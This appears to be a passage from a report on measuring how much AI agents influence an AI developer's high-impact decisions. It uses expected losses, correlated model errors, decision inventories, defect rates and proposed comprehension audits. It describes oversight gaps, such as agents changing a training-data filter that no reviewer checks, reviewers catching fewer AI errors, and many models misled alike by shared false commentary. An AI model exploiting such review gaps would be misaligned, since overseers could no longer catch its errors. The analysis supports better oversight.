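The expected loss is what the company would lose to mistakes in an average year. It is calculated by multiplying the number of decisions by the share that are wrong and the loss per mistake. Four of the 202,004 decisions account for 96% of the expected loss, while refunds make up 99% of the decisions and account for less than 1% of it.

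A threshold of $1 million per decision would leave only the four training and release decisions in the count, and these account for 96% of the expected loss. Lowering the threshold to include credit decisions would raise the count to 2,004, but the decisions counted would still cover only 99% of the expected loss.

The 96% depends on a guess that 5% of training and release decisions go wrong, and that error rate is the hardest of the three to check. The company makes about 4,000 refund mistakes a year, so a sample of refunds would give a good estimate of the refund error rate. But it makes only four training and release decisions a year, which at a 5% error rate would produce one mistake every five years on average. Even ten years without a mistake would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 7%.

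The ranking is less sensitive to the error rate than the percentage is. If the true error rate were 0.5%, the four decisions would still account for 72% of the expected loss. The rate would have to fall to 0.19% before refunds and credit together accounted for as much.

The company's accounts would usually suggest the opposite. In about four years out of five, it would lose roughly $380,000 on refunds and credit and nothing on its models. A manager who looked only at last year's losses would assign the reviewers to credit.

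The table also leaves out harm to outsiders, such as a customer losing a home or business after a wrong credit decision. The company could report such harms in their own units, such as "60 wrong credit decisions" beside the $300,000. It could also describe in words the worst plausible result of a release.

### When mistakes arrive together

Connected mistakes leave the expected loss unchanged but make the worst case larger, as in the earlier example of 1,000 grants of computing time. The next table compares four training and release decisions that go wrong independently with four that all rely on one model's advice, where there is a 5% chance that a single flaw spoils all four.

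| | Independent mistakes | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of any loss in a year | 19% | 5% |
| Chance of losing $200 million | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 20 |

A shared flaw gives the company more good years but makes its bad years much worse. If the company could survive losing $100 million but not $150 million, the shared flaw would raise its chance of ruin in a given year from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20. Few real flaws would spoil every decision, so the true risk is probably between the two columns.

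The same model might advise on both refunds and credit. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats this as a different problem from the failure of a single agent, because the combined risk can exceed what an institution tolerates even when each agent looks acceptable on its own. A count can't show this, since four decisions count as four whether they rely on one model or on separate models.

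### How far several models would help

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a farm that plants a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that it can do harm even without an unexpected shock. The users' decisions can be worse overall than if each had judged separately, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate for each user.

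*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) defines a related idea, outcome homogenisation, as the extent to which particular people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. For example, three companies could each wrongly reject two of the same ten good candidates, an error rate of 20%. If they all reject the same two, those two get no job offers. If they reject six different candidates between them, the error rate is still 20%, but everyone gets an offer from at least one company.

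This example comes from *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), which also examines commercial AI services on eleven datasets. In one set of spoken digits, three services failed on 22%, 26% and 47% of the recordings. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed together on 2.7% of the recordings, but they did so on 12.9%. In every dataset, shared failures exceeded the rate expected if failures were independent.

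Improving one of the three services did little for items that all three had got wrong. On average, only 10% of a service's improvements were on items that the other two had also got wrong, although such items made up 27% of those it could have improved on. The services date from 2020 to 2022, before most organisations used language models.

Newer evidence supports this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

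This weakens the common safeguard of having a second model check the first. Suppose the first model gets 100 questions wrong, and the second gets 50 of those wrong too. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those 50, the check misses 30 mistakes. If they picked among the wrong answers at random, it would miss about 17. A second model is still worth using, but it catches fewer mistakes than an independent checker would.

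Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much adding models can help:

Variance of the average = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

Here N is the number of models, σ² is how much one model's behaviour varies for reasons unrelated to the right answer, and ρ is the average correlation between models. Adding models shrinks only the first term. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's trades not explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. A single model had a variance of 0.021, and adding models could not bring it below 0.010. By the formula, eight models would reduce it to about 0.011, so a ninth would barely lower it further.

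They too found that more capable models behaved more alike. In their data, models from the same company were not significantly more alike, whereas Kim and colleagues found that such models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues' larger study is more reliable on this point, because seven models give only 21 pairs. Buying advice from a second company probably helps somewhat, though less than buyers might expect from the different brand names.

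Models can also fail together because they read the same material. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that replacing random traders with language models brought prices closer to the true value. They then gave every model the same false commentary, claiming the stated fair value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. The commentary told the models how to trade, so this is an extreme test in an artificial setting. But three different models that read the same corrupted experiment records could plausibly all recommend the same bad data mix.

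The case against monoculture has limits. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that people also make correlated mistakes, as when hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates. When Toups and colleagues compared AI models with dermatologists on images of skin disease, the dermatologists' successes and failures coincided even more than the models' did. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when all decisions depend on one algorithm. In their simulations of hiring, a single algorithm that averaged many independent estimates chose better candidates than separate algorithms did, although they doubt whether companies could combine their algorithms in practice.

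Another of their arguments doesn't carry over to an AI developer. They note that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. But the number of training runs that can fail in a year isn't fixed. Their simulations also measure the average quality of the people hired, while a company worried about ruin cares most about the worst case.

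### What an inventory can reveal

The inventory behind the count is more useful than the total for finding these weaknesses. The invented company's inventory might look like this.

| Decision | Model that advises | Named human owner | What agents may do without approval | What people check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Model A | Head of customer service | Pay up to $100 | 200 refunds a month |
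| Credit | Model A | None | Nothing | Every recommendation |
| Training runs and releases | Model A | Research director | Change the data filter | The final memo |

Most obviously, the count shows that Model A advises on everything. The company can add up the expected losses for each model, which come to $10.38 million for Model A, and then ask what would happen if that model gave bad advice for a month. The company should do the same for shared data and suppliers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that critical functions can all depend on a few cloud and model providers, so two different models on the same cloud could stop working at once.

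A model can cause problems even if it has no flaw. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on how insurers could cover AI agents, notes that when a provider retires a widely used model, the risks of many businesses can change at once. The replacement may be just as accurate overall but decide individual cases differently. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research in which equally accurate models gave conflicting predictions about the same people. The company should therefore treat a change of model as a high-impact decision if the model advises on credit or training runs.

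The table also shows that nobody owns the credit decisions. Officers check every recommendation, but if the model began refusing too many people from one town, each officer would see only a few of the cases, and no one would be responsible for noticing the pattern.

The last two columns show where agents' permissions exceed the company's review. Agents can change the data filter without approval, and people check only the final memo, which may not mention the filter. A change that ruins a $50 million run could therefore go through without anyone reviewing it. The company could fix this by requiring approval for filter changes above a set size, but the count would still be four.

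The inventory shows where AI advice is concentrated. If agents advised on 36 of 60 high-impact decisions, those 36 might be spread across the company or include every decision about safety tests. The second pattern is more worrying, because a flaw in the advice could weaken the tests that are meant to catch it.

A count is only as reliable as the entries it is based on. Government inventories have left out important uses, and a model that staff use without permission will not be counted.

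### Reading the count with defect rates

An inventory shows where AI could do damage but not how often it makes mistakes, so Chan and colleagues want companies to read the count together with a separate measure of defects in AI-generated work. In the earlier example, AI influenced 30 high-impact decisions in spring and 36 in summer. Suppose the defect rate is the chance that the AI's advice on a given decision was flawed.

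| | AI-influenced decisions | Defect rate | Decisions with flawed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| Summer, if the agents improve | 36 | 5% | 1.8 |
| Summer, if they get worse | 36 | 15% | 5.4 |

The count rises by 20% in both summer scenarios, but the amount of flawed advice falls by 40% in one and rises by 80% in the other.

To measure defects, a company would randomly sample code changes, analyses of experiments and logs from monitoring training runs. For each item, it would record what kind of human review it received, how much AI helped with the review, what defects people found, how serious they were and how long they took to find.

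A company can count only the defects somebody notices. Suppose the 100 analyses produced each quarter contain ten defects. Reviewers find eight in spring but only four in summer, when they are busier. The recorded defect rate halves even though the agents have not improved. Chan and colleagues say that a rise in defects is evidence of a greater need for oversight only if the level of oversight has stayed the same. They also warn that existing checks may catch human errors more reliably than AI errors.

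Reviewers seem to be getting busier. Bodkin and colleagues studied code submissions to open-source AI projects and found that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines in spring 2026 than in early 2024. The rate fell to 36% of its earlier level for submissions with signs of AI use and to 46% for the others. Better code could explain part of the drop, and company teams may work differently than open-source ones. Still, a developer whose defect rate is falling should check whether its reviewers still spend as long on each item, and could test them with planted errors.

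More AI involvement can reduce risk if the AI is more reliable than the people it replaces. Suppose staff would get 8% of the training and release decisions wrong without AI advice, and 5% with it. At four decisions a year, introducing AI advice would raise the count from zero to four but reduce the expected annual loss from $16 million to $10 million. Chan and colleagues raise the same possibility when they discuss agents' permissions, but offer no data showing that it has happened.

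A company that wants to rely on this argument needs to know how often its own staff were wrong, which few companies are likely to have recorded for decisions this rare. It also has to consider the worst case, in which all four decisions are wrong. The chance of that would be about 1 in 24,000 if people's mistakes were independent, compared with 1 in 20 for the shared flaw in the AI. The real difference is probably smaller, because the same five committee members approve every run and may share a misconception. A company that could absorb a $200 million loss would do better with the AI, but one that would go bankrupt might reasonably accept a higher expected loss to avoid that risk.

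### The missing threshold

Bodkin and colleagues object that nobody has said which values of such a metric indicate too much risk, so a company can publish the number and carry on as before. They also object that the metrics OpenAI and Anthropic publish do not test whether staff understand the work.

They propose comprehension audits, which test the people instead of the product. An audit would work roughly as follows.

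1. Auditors with expert technical knowledge follow the company's research and choose a contribution, such as a new dataset. They pick some at random and others because the work is important or the review looks weak.
2. They study the code, experiments and records before they tell the people responsible.
3. They question those people in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, much like a thesis defence, at too short notice for anyone to cram. Staff may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers.
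4. They grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. At least one person must be able to explain each important aspect, and must have understood it when the team did the work.
5. After a failure, the company pauses the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the team has closed the gap. Repeated failures suspend the unit's authority to release anything.

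The team must understand the design, the code and the research process in depth, and be familiar with the findings. It doesn't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since often nobody in the field can. For the training run, auditors might ask why the agents left certain old experiments out of the memo. If nobody knew, the team could fail and have to delay the launch until someone had gone through the records.

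The number of audits needed depends on how common failures are. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance, so they would have to rely more on warning signs to choose their cases.

This proposal answers the objection about thresholds better than a limit on the count would, because it specifies who must stop and when, but no company has tried it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of about 22 audits, which would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, excluding the auditors' initial training. They concede that a pilot that found no gaps couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were bad at finding gaps. They also recommend that the company not choose its own auditors, because auditors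 who depend on it for money or access might hesitate to fail a team.

A team can pass even if its decision was wrong, because the grading rules explicitly don't count an error of scientific judgement as a failure of comprehension. A team could also understand its own work perfectly without knowing that ten other teams use the same faulty data. The company still needs its inventory to find that overlap.

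The audits also need a list of decisions to choose from, which the count provides. In the invented portfolio, auditors could examine all four training and release decisions instead of sampling. The company could also add a rule for individual decisions, such as requiring a named person to compare the agents' advice with the original records before any training run above $10 million starts. It wouldn't need to agree on how many AI-influenced decisions are too many to do this.

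### Delays, targets and comparisons

Chan and colleagues worry that there may be little time left to respond once a trend in such a metric looks alarming. They also point out that a small change in a metric can accompany a large change in reality. Suppose AI influences 59 of a developer's 60 high-impact decisions, and people alone still choose the direction of research. If AI takes over that choice too, the count rises by only one, but the last thing slowing the research down may be gone. Besides watching agents' permissions, the developer can get earlier warning by listing in advance the few decisions where it would consider any AI influence a major change.

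A bigger problem arises if managers have to meet a target. Hedden and Raghavan cite Goodhart's Law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Suppose the board tells the research director to halve the number of AI-influenced training and release decisions. The director could merge four $50 million commitments into two of $100 million. The count would halve, but the expected loss would stay at $10 million and a single mistake would cost twice as much. Staff could also relabel AI advice as background information or move a decision just below the threshold.

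No published study has tested how companies would manipulate this particular count. The closest evidence, the high-impact labels that some US agencies removed around the April deadline, is ambiguous. In Hedden and Raghavan's model of how people game evaluations, gaming works best when there is only one evaluation, because a trick that raises one score leaves the others unchanged, while real improvement raises them all. A board that looked at the count together with the money committed, the defect rate and a few comprehension audits would notice that the merged launches had changed only the count. It should also avoid tying bonuses to the count, since it needs honest labels more than a low number.

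Comparisons between companies are weaker still, even if both use the same definitions and publish their error ranges. Suppose one developer makes four $50 million commitments a year and another makes 40 $5 million commitments, each with a 5% chance of total loss. The second has ten times the count but the same expected loss, and if its mistakes are independent, it is much less likely to lose $50 million in a year. A regulator that used the counts to decide which developer to inspect would choose the wrong one. It would also need to know the size of each commitment and which AI models influenced it.
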